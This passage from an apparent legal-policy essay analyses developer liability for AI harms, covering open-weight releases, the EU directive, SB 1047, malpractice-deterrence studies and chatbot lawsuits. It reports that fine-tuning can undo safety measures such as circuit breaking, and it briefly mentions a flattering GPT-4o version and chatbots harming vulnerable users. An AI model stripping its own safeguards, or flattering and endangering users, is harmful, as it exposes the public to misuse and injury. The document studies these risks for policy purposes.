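|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | 15% | No |
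| F's share spread in proportion | $60 million | $40 million | Nothing | 30% | No |
| Joint and several, D repays B | $80 million | $20 million | Nothing | 40% | Just |
| Joint and several, D cannot repay | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing | 50% | Yes |

A legislature could thus change B's decision without changing the standard of care. But joint liability also makes B pay for F's fault, which B may have had little power to prevent. It also gives B a reason to stop supplying start-ups that could not pay their share.

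California mixes the rules. Since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986, defendants have been jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and damaged property, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and grief. If $70 million of the award were economic and $30 million non-economic, the victims could collect $79 million from B, which is all of the economic part and 30% of the rest. B could then seek reimbursement from D. A California appeals court decided in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983) that solvent defendants should share an insolvent one's portion. D would owe B two-fifths of the economic loss, or $28 million, which would leave B paying $51 million.

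The stranger's wrecked computers are a purely economic loss. If the whole $100 million loss were economic, B would pay $60 million if D were solvent and $100 million if D were insolvent. On the table's figures, B would take the precaution only if D were insolvent, so B has more reason to be careful when its customers couldn't pay their share of the damages.

Two other California decisions suggest different outcomes. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the fault for an attack outside a bar on the attacker and 20% on the bar, and the appeals court let the bar's share of the non-economic damages stay at 20%. If a jury treated U similarly, B's share of those damages would fall sharply. But in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), another appeals court refused to apply Proposition 51 among companies that are strictly liable for the same defective product. A bicycle company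 was liable for the entire loss, although another company had made the defective part. If a California court decided that B, F and D had all supplied one defective product, each could be liable for the stranger's entire loss.

### The European Union's answer

European Union legislation has settled several points that American judges are still working out. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, so a European claimant would not have to argue that point, as the plaintiff did in *Garcia*. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness.

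Components include software and connected digital services. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. B would not be liable if the defect came from F's design of the assistant rather than from the base model, much as in *O'Neil*.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. If B's pre-release risk assessment had covered fine-tuning for programming, F could therefore argue that its change was not substantial. B might be tempted to write a narrow assessment,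 but courts also consider foreseeable uses when they decide whether a product was defective.

(The EU's AI Act, a separate regulation, has its own rules on when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to fall under them.)

U's crime would do less to shield B from liability than it would in the United States. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the directive does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if F were insolvent, B or D would bear the loss instead of the victim. National law governs how the companies divide the compensation among themselves.

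The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. If B had deleted its test results, that would probably hurt B's case more than the stranger's.

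Only individuals have these rights, which cover death, injury, and damage to property or data. They don't cover property used only for work, or data used even partly for work. If U's program wrecked a family's laptop in Lyon, the family could use the directive against B. A Lyon business with the same damage would have to rely on French law outside the directive, and might have to prove fault.

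## Assigning responsibility for open-weight models

Suppose B publishes its model's weights instead of selling access to it. F downloads and fine-tunes them, then posts its own version online for anyone to use. Three years after B's release, U uses F's version to attack a regional electricity network and causes $2 billion of damage. F has no money and U has disappeared, so the victims sue B, where nobody has ever heard of either of them.

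### What B can no longer do

If B had kept the weights private, it would have had three years to notice suspicious requests, close accounts and repair the model. Having published them, B can still issue a corrected version and ask hosts such as Hugging Face to remove dangerous derivatives, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. According to Ramakrishnan, attempts to build safeguards that later training cannot weaken have not yet succeeded and may never succeed.

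Accidents also become harder to stop. If B discovered that its model sometimes encouraged vulnerable users to commit suicide, an example Ramakrishnan gives, the faulty copies would stay in use.

The victims' case therefore depends mostly on what B did before it published the weights, when it had to consider several years of possible harm. Suppose publication creates a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack for five years, after which newer models make B's irrelevant. The expected harm is $50 million. B could first offer the model from its own servers for six months, watch how people try to misuse it and fix the problems it finds. If this trial cost B $3 million and halved the later risk, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm. If B expected to bear 15% of any loss, the trial would reduce its expected liability by $3.75 million, which is more than the trial costs. But if B were liable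 only for harm in the first two years after release, the reduction would be just $1.5 million, and B would publish at once.

### Testing and staged release

Tests of the model as B built it reveal little about what F's version can do. A careful developer would also have its own staff alter a copy to find out what a capable modifier could get from it. The staff won't find everything because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a little fine-tuning or extra software can make a model much better at a task, and people may discover the best methods only after release.

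A court would normally judge B by what B could have learned at the time, which protects it from blame for techniques nobody had yet invented. But B knows that techniques improve. If its altered copy came close to being able to attack an electricity network, the victims could argue that B should have left a margin for three years of progress.

B could also release the model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of its GPT-2 language model first and held back the larger ones because it feared misuse. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic more recently gave a powerful model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Anthropic did not publish that model's weights, but the same order would suit an open release. The electricity company could have used B's model to find and repair weaknesses in its network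 before U could get a copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In many states, people who claim that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. In a negligence claim, they must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Leaving text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data could serve as both. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would keep the model from learning about such weapons.

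The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). One model trained on all the data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filtering removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a second program to put the harmless ones back in the last stage of training. The second program used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

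The team then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. They discarded some questions that models could answer by guesswork. On the original four-option test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on this material, and about the same on unrelated subjects. When the answer options were not shown side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance.

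Next the team trained the filtered models on text about the topics that had been filtered out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. The second result matters in F's case because F may have weakened the safeguards by accident while trying only to build a better programming assistant.

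B's lawyers would have several answers. These models were far smaller than frontier models, and the team had not trained them to hold a conversation. The models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with that problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined modifier, though they think the modifier may find it hard to obtain good training material. They also tried teaching the models false biology and found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering.

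Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. O'Brien et al. discuss two other 2025 studies, Maini et al. and Li et al., in which removing toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

In the electricity case, the biggest difficulty is that U needed hacking skills rather than knowledge of biology. B wants its model to write and repair software, and much of what helps a programmer find a weakness also helps an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a developer can remove a model's hacking skills without damaging its programming skills. Their results would therefore help the victims of a biological attack much more than the victims of this one.

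The date of B's training also matters. A developer that trained its model before August 2025 could say that nobody had yet shown filtering to work at this scale, but one that trained later would have to explain why it didn't try filtering. Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their data, and victims could present this as an emerging industry custom. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these developers had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked, so victims might need discovery to establish what the custom was.

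### California's vetoed SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required precautions of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but Rhode Island's first liability bill later used its thresholds.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's text, which sets the thresholds at 10^26 operations and $100 million for a base model, and 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning that creates a new covered model. F spent far less than that, so B would have been the only developer with duties under the bill.

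Those duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but the definition contained what looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the clause would have covered only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million, and missed almost everybody who fine-tunes models. A court might have corrected the mistake, or relied on another clause that covered copies combined with other software.

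If F's version counted, B would have had duties at two points. Before training the model, it would have needed a written safety protocol that included tests for the dangers of later modification. Before release, it would have had to:

- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests;
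- take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards;
- take reasonable care to make harm traceable to the model or derivative that caused it, as far as that was possible.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, B could not have released the model. B would also have needed the ability to shut down only the models it controlled, so this requirement did not rule out open release. A later California bill would have required developers only to disclose whether they had kept this ability, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

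The electricity attack would qualify as a critical harm if the model had carried it out or given U precise instructions. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other covered models and their derivatives did not count as "elsewhere". B therefore could not have used this exclusion by showing that a competitor's frontier model would have given U the same information.

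The attorney general could have sued B for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeated violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million. B could not have used its licence terms to pass this liability on to F. The bill gave the victims no right to sue under it, but left their ordinary claims intact.

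In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models it covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He did not mention open weights, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

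His first objection is strong for a dangerous model that someone trains cheaply from scratch. It is weaker for F's version, because the bill's drafters evidently meant to make B consider cheap modifications of its model. The second objection is weaker once B publishes the weights, because B then cannot control where anyone uses them.

### The same attack under other rules

Under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill, the victims would not have to show that B was careless. The table compares the three approaches.

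| Rule | What the claimant must show about B | Effect of the three-year gap | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | It broke one of its duties, for example by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No fixed limit | The attorney general |
| Catastrophic-harm bill | It released the weights, and the attack was reasonably foreseeable | Within the five-year period | Victims and the attorney general |
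| Ordinary negligence | It was careless before release, and this caused the attack | B can argue that U had other models by then | Victims |

The five-year rule covers models derived from the published weights as well as exact copies, so F's changes would not by themselves protect B. But it is unclear whether B would escape liability if the attack came in year six. Another clause makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. A court would have to decide whether the open-weight clause narrows that rule or only adds to it. Victims would also have six years to sue after discovering the injury, so B could face a claim more than a decade after publishing the weights.

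A negligence claim has no five-year limit, but it tends to get weaker with time. By the third year, other equally capable open models might have been available to U. If B could show that U would otherwise have used one of them, B's carelessness would not have caused the loss. B could try the same argument under the catastrophic-harm bill. It would work best for a model that was unremarkable when B released it, and worst for one that was the first of its kind.

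Product liability might not apply. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could treat an open release as commercial distribution if the developer gave the model away to increase demand for its other products. If B had no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly would not apply, and the victims would have to rely on negligence.

### Brand-name drugs and generic copies

Courts have considered whether a company should pay for harm from a copy of its product that somebody else made. In the United States, the maker of a generic drug must generally use the same warning label as the brand-name version, so it cannot add its own warning. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), twins alleged that a generic drug their mother took to prevent premature labour had injured their brains before birth. They sued Novartis, which had once sold the brand-name version, for failing to update its warning. Novartis had not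 made the pills, and had sold its rights to the drug in 2001, about six years before the mother took them. The California Supreme Court still let the claim go ahead.

Lawyers call this innovator liability. Courts in most states reject such claims, usually because they think a company should not have to pay for a product it neither made nor sold. Massachusetts allows them only if the brand-name maker was reckless.

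The California decision would help the victims of the electricity attack in two ways. Novartis, like B, had made a decision whose effects passed into copies it did not sell. Years before the injury, it had also lost the power to correct the problem, but the court did not think this ended its responsibility for its earlier carelessness.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A generic manufacturer has to copy the brand-name label, whereas F was free to change B's model and did. A brand-name maker that still owns its drug can correct the warning on every generic version by updating its own label, but B can't repair F's copy. *T.H.* was also about a warning that might have changed a doctor's decision, while no warning would have stopped U.

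Some of the differences between drugs and open-weight models favour the victims. Competitors can copy a drug without the original maker's consent once its patents expire, but B chose to let anyone copy its model. A generic manufacturer makes its own pills, while F's version consists largely of the model B trained, so B would find it harder to argue that the harmful product was not its own. A court that rejects innovator liability for drugs could still hold B liable in negligence for deciding to publish the model.

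### Would liability end open releases?

The argument for liability is that B is often the only company that can reduce the risk before it spreads. B chooses the training data and decides whether to publish the model. F may not know enough about the model to find its dangers, and U does not care. If B expects to pay nothing for later attacks, it has little financial reason to hold the six-month trial or filter its data. Williams and colleagues expect that regulation will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, although they doubt that a developer can predict every modification.

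If developers stopped publishing weights in response, as Ball fears, research would suffer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, generally need the weights, not just API access. Open release also lets academics check companies' safety claims and makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Ramakrishnan notes that American open models might spread American influence over AI standards, but that foreign governments could also use them to improve their weapons and intelligence work.

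Size thresholds resolve part of this objection. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them, but withheld the dangerous material they had filtered out. Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than 1/4,000 of the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and the catastrophic-harm bill, so neither bill would have affected the release. The catastrophic-harm bill also exempts accredited universities. Negligence law has no such threshold, but a small model is less likely to enable a disaster.

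Thresholds do not help researchers who need the weights of the largest models. B could give those weights to selected researchers under a contract and offer everyone else an API, which Ramakrishnan calls structured access. This would preserve some of the research, though B would choose who could do it. It would do much less for competition, because a start-up like F could not build on the weights without B's permission.

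How much harm B prevents by keeping its weights private depends on what others have already published. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months, though the gap may have changed since. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the few companies that dominate the frontier, where closed release is the most common approach. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published capable models, and an American court may struggle to collect damages from them. If one of them has already released a model as dangerous as B's, a liability rule that keeps B's weights private deprives researchers of a useful model and barely slows an attacker. But if B's model would be the first open one that could be used to attack an electricity network, a delay of even six to twelve months could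 give network operators time to repair the weaknesses it can find.

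## Whether liability has made companies invest in safety

In the running example, B compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid. Real companies may not do this, because their managers may not know what the law requires, may leave lawsuits to an insurer, or may worry far more about bad publicity than about damages. Most research on whether liability makes people more careful concerns doctors and drivers. There is less on manufacturers, and lawsuits over AI models are too recent for comparable studies.

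### Comparing states

If accidents increase after a state limits lawsuits, the limit may not be the cause, because accident rates also depend on the economy, the weather, and progress in medicine and engineering. Legislatures also don't change the law at random. Most states that cap malpractice awards did so during the insurance and litigation crisis of the 1980s, when other things in their hospitals may have been changing too. Spending on safety would be a more direct measure than accidents, but companies seldom publish it, and much engineering work makes a product both better and safer.

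Researchers can estimate the effect of liability law by comparing states that changed their law with states that did not. Suppose preventable injuries rise from 100 to 108 per 10,000 patients in states that introduce a cap on damages, and from 90 to 95 in states that don't. Researchers subtract the second rise from the first and attribute the remaining 3 injuries per 10,000 patients to the cap. This estimate is right only if injuries would have risen by the same amount in both groups without the cap. Researchers can check whether injuries in the two groups moved together before the law changed. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

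The answer can also depend heavily on the statistical model. In *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, Donohue and Ho studied states that adopted caps between 1991 and 2004. They found that conventional estimates of the caps' effects changed sharply with the choice of model. Using a method they considered more reliable, they found no evidence that caps affected the number of claims against doctors.

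### Doctors and damage caps

Malpractice caps usually limit damages for pain and suffering, which generally make up more than half of an award. If the fear of damages makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, looked for this in national samples of hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and in surveys about cancer screening from 1987 to 2008. They found no significant change in any of their measures. They also studied a different kind of reform, in which about 14 states stopped judging doctors by local customary practice and switched to a national standard during the period. Where care was worse than average, the law therefore began to require better care.

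The table gives some of their simplest estimates. A minus sign means care improved. The middle column shows the largest deterioration consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

| Measure of poor care | Change after a damage cap | Largest increase not ruled out | Change after a higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | +0.8% | 6.6% | −7.6% |
| Hospital admissions that good outpatient care would prevent | +0.3% | 4.9% | −47.4% |
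| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | 5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | 6.9% | −40.3% |

Frakes and Jena attribute the difference to how courts judge doctors. A doctor who does what other doctors do is usually safe from liability, even if a better treatment exists. Higher damages therefore give that doctor little reason to improve, except to guard against a court misunderstanding the custom. If the standard changes, though, the doctor has to do something new to stay safe from liability.

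The same could happen to B. If courts mostly judge a developer by what other developers do, raising damages may only make B more anxious to match its competitors. A statute or ruling that required a particular test could have a larger effect at the same level of damages. This fits Weil's complaint that negligence law gives developers no reason to go beyond established precautions, though the study tested a higher standard of care, not the strict liability he wants.

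The improvements in the last column call for some caution because only a few states switched standards, and a state with unusually poor care might have drifted back towards the average anyway. Frakes and Jena looked for such a trend before the switch and did not find one. When they added more controls, the estimated fall in preventable admissions shrank from 47% to 22%, although the other estimates held up or grew. The new standard may also have worked by informing doctors about better treatment rather than by making them afraid of being sued. The later journal version, Frakes and Jena (2016), presents the finding only as evidence that quality "may improve" when the law requires more.

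When the national standard was lower than a state's existing practice, care mostly did not get worse. Doctors who already exceeded the legal minimum apparently had other reasons to do so.

Most caps also limit liability only partly. California's $250,000 cap would have needed to rise to $1.257 million by the end of 2021 to keep its original purchasing power, according to the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022). A study that records only whether a state has a cap misses this gradual tightening by inflation. Frakes and Jena therefore ran a second analysis that accounted for the size of each cap and for inflation. They still found no significant effect, but they could not rule out that eliminating malpractice awards would increase hospital deaths by 17% or injuries to mothers by 33%. The results are much better evidence about reducing liability than about removing it, which Illinois's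 SB 3444 would have done for the largest AI disasters.

### More mistakes, but not more deaths

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reached a different result. They compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. In their working paper, preventable injuries in hospital rose by 10% to 15% in the five states after the caps. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), the published version, also associates caps with more preventable harm.

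The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Zabinski and Black found that care worsened gradually and that most of the additional mistakes were not serious enough to kill anyone. Frakes and Jena's hospital data end in 2005, just as the last of these caps was introduced, so they cover almost none of the years in which the harm would have appeared.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed the working paper for the online law journal Jotwell, found its result intriguing but somewhat surprising, because negligent doctors pay so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives nothing, so about 17 in 1,000 injured patients receive money. Insurance covers most of these payments, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on that doctor's own record. The study also relied on billing records, which miss many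 injuries, and, as it acknowledges, some other change in the five states might be responsible for the result.

If caps did cause the additional injuries, even a weak threat of liability was influencing how hospitals and doctors worked. B faces a stronger threat in the running example, with a 50% chance that a court holds it liable. But hospitals treat many patients and can learn from repeated mistakes, while B may have no similar record to learn from before its first serious accident.

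*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in the medical journal JAMA, covered 37 studies published since 1990 and found that most had results closer to Frakes and Jena's. Some studies appear in more than one row below.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Found no association with liability | Found at least limited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
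| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The review concluded that greater liability "at least in its current form" was not associated with better care. But counting how many studies found a significant effect can hide a small one. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a preventable injury, and a cap on damages raises this to 2.2%. In a study of 10,000 patients before the cap and 10,000 after it, the expected numbers of injuries would be 200 and 220. Chance alone often produces a gap of 20, so the difference would probably not be statistically significant. With 100,000 patients in each group, the expected numbers would be 2,000 and 2,200, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

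An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), cautioned that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it combined changes in the law with very different measures of liability, such as premiums and numbers of claims. The editorial also noted that doctors tend to know the law poorly and to respond little to real differences in their exposure to liability. Frontier developers employ lawyers to follow changes in the law, so they may respond more than doctors do.

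### Drivers who could no longer sue each other

Another test began in the 1970s, when some states introduced no-fault car insurance. Under this system, injured drivers claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash, and can sue the other driver only if their injuries are serious enough or their costs high enough. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits after car accidents, increased road deaths by about 6%. Across the whole country, an increase of that size would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year. The study covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had mixed up the two changes. Cohen and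 Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits. Deaths also rose more where the restrictions on suing were tighter, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause.

But when they looked only at the four-year window around each change, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the much smaller sample. Some earlier studies had found increases, some decreases and some no effect. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* covers all states from 1982 to 1994 and allows for the possibility that accident rates influenced which states adopted no-fault. It too found higher death rates under no-fault. Engstrom's review still called the evidence on driving mixed.

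Drivers have a reason to be careful even if nobody can sue them, since they could die in a crash. If the threat of a lawsuit still matters to them, it might matter more to B, whose staff are in no danger when a customer's computers fail. But B's precaution costs $4 million a year, while a driver can slow down for free.

The study also found that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers, apparently because newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance therefore depends on insurers inspecting models and charging more for dangerous ones. If they charged every developer the same premium, insurance could weaken developers' incentive to invest in safety.

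Rubin and Shepherd even associated state reforms to limit liability with an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, between 1981 and 2000. Caps on damages for pain and suffering and limits on product liability were among the reforms that seemed to reduce deaths, possibly because lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them. Deaths rose after another reform, which changed how courts treat compensation that victims receive from other sources. The estimate covers many kinds of accident and several reforms, so it is hard to tell which companies changed their behaviour, if any did.

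### Manufacturers, inventors and pilots

B is more like a manufacturer than a doctor. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid claims over defective designs.

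That is probably the most encouraging result for people who want liability to pay for safety research, but it doesn't measure safety. A company might respond to lawsuits by designing a safer product, or by replacing a profitable one that had become too risky to sell. Complicated and dangerous products may also both require more research and attract more claims. Nobody knows where frontier developers would be on the curve. B's expected damages of $3 million a year are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but full liability for catastrophes might put B in the range where research declines.

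*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices. The decline was mainly among inventors in those states, and was largest in fields where doctors faced the most malpractice claims. Presumably, doctors who feared lawsuits had been willing to pay for devices that reduced the risk of a mistake, and demand for those devices fell when doctors had less to fear.

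D's liability could create a similar market. If D had to pay for harm its product caused, it might choose the model with the best safeguards, and B would have a commercial reason to build them even if nobody could sue B. But the study counted patents rather than injuries, and some of the lost inventions may have done more to protect doctors in court than patients. The number of highest-quality patents did not fall.

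*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found an effect in the opposite direction. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against the makers of small aircraft once the aircraft turned 18 years old. The paper compared aircraft younger and older than that limit. Accidents became less likely once owners could no longer sue the maker, and pilots and owners appeared to take more care.

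The study suggests that protecting one company from lawsuits can make others more careful. If D could never recover money from B, it might test F's assistant more thoroughly before putting it in a product. The stranger whose computers U's program wrecks could not respond in the same way, because the stranger does not operate the program or even know that it exists. The study doesn't show that liability makes manufacturers careless. The makers had designed and sold those aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so it could not measure whether the threat of lawsuits had improved the designs.

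### Whether other pressures already do the work

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) used evidence of this kind to question product liability altogether. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* argues that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators can ban or penalise unsafe ones. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine and found no convincing sign that liability had reduced accidents. They also argued that insurance already compensates many victims, and estimated that each dollar a victim receives through liability costs at least another dollar in legal and administrative expenses.

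The size of those expenses matters in the running example, where the table adds a dollar of legal costs for each dollar of B's expected damages.

| | Expected harm | Precaution | Legal costs | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $20 million | None | None | $20 million |
| B expects to bear 15% of any loss | $20 million | None | $3 million | $23 million |
| B expects to bear 50% of any loss | $10 million | $4 million | $5 million | $19 million |

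Weak liability is the worst of the three because it adds legal costs without changing what B does. Liability strong enough to change B's decision is the best, but by only $1 million. The table leaves out any value in compensating victims. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that produces lawsuits but too little pressure to change behavior, which fairly describes B's position at 15%.

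Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the sceptics had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a handful of studies. A study that fails to find an effect may be too weak to detect one. They also objected to treating tort law as only a device for reducing accidents, because it also lets an injured person hold the company that wronged them to account, which neither a regulator nor a health insurer does. That is a good reason to keep product liability, but it doesn't help predict whether B will pay for the precaution.

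Polinsky and Shavell's two other pressures, from customers and from regulation, are uneven for AI. As Weil points out, people who aren't a company's customers can't take their business elsewhere. AI is also less regulated than aircraft or vaccines, whose makers need government approval before they sell anything. Liability is not fully separate from these pressures, because a lawsuit can give customers and regulators information they would otherwise never see.

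### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Lawsuits over young people's use of chatbots are the closest thing to a test of how liability affects AI companies. Character Technologies and OpenAI changed their products soon after families sued them. This timing suggests that liability was effective, but the evidence is weaker because other events in the same period could also explain the changes.

| Lawsuit | Change to the product | Other pressure at the time |
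|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024: the mother of Sewell Setzer sues Character Technologies | The same day, the company announces further protections for minors and a notice after an hour of use | National news coverage of his death |
| December 9, 2024: two Texas families sue | December 12: the company describes a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | The Texas attorney general announces an investigation on December 12 |
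| August 26, 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI describes planned safeguards, and it launches parental controls on September 29 | Attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children, and the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry |
| September 2025: more families sue Character Technologies | October 29: the company says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and two senators propose a federal ban for minors |

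Companies began some safety work before they were sued. Character Technologies said in October 2024 that it had recently added a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. A company cannot design, build and test a safeguard on the day it is sued, so some of this work came before the first suit. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and introduced reminders to take a break in early August, before the Raine family sued. The companies may have acted because they expected lawsuits, which is how deterrence is supposed to work. They may also have been responding to complaints or to their own staff.

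The October 2025 change was a much bigger sacrifice than adding a warning message, because Character Technologies gave up its main product for a whole group of users. The company attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits or the ruling five months earlier that had let the claims over the app's design proceed. OpenAI's August 26 post referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In November, describing its approach to mental health litigation, OpenAI said it would keep improving its technology independently of any lawsuit. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so neither had to publish annual reports that might have described the legal risk to investors.

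These explanations are weak evidence that liability made no difference. A company has reason not to connect a safety change with a lawsuit, since a jury might take that as an admission that the earlier version was unsafe. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove that the original product was defective. California has a similar rule for negligence claims, but its Supreme Court refused to extend it to strict product liability claims in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Some families suing OpenAI in California make both kinds of claim. The court in *Ault* doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep evidence from a jury, and OpenAI's changes are consistent with that.

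Meta, a rough comparison, had not faced a prominent suit like the Raines' from a family over one of its chatbots, though it was already defending many claims about social media. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm or suicide with teenagers or have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. Bad publicity and the prospect of a Senate investigation were apparently enough to prompt a quick change, so it is harder to credit the lawsuits alone for what OpenAI and Character Technologies did.

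But much of the publicity came from the lawsuits. The complaints put the victims' conversations before reporters and legislators, and Setzer's mother supported SB 243, the California bill on companion chatbots. The resulting law requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. A lawsuit can therefore change a company's behaviour by leading to a new law, even if the company never expects to lose the case. However, the same deaths might have led to the same law without any lawsuits.

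A company's investment in safety does not show how much safer its products became. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers across several kinds of mental health conversation, but the company chose the tests and decided which answers counted as satisfactory. No outside study has established how many injuries the update prevented, and users who know how to get around a safeguard may be among those most at risk.

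### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

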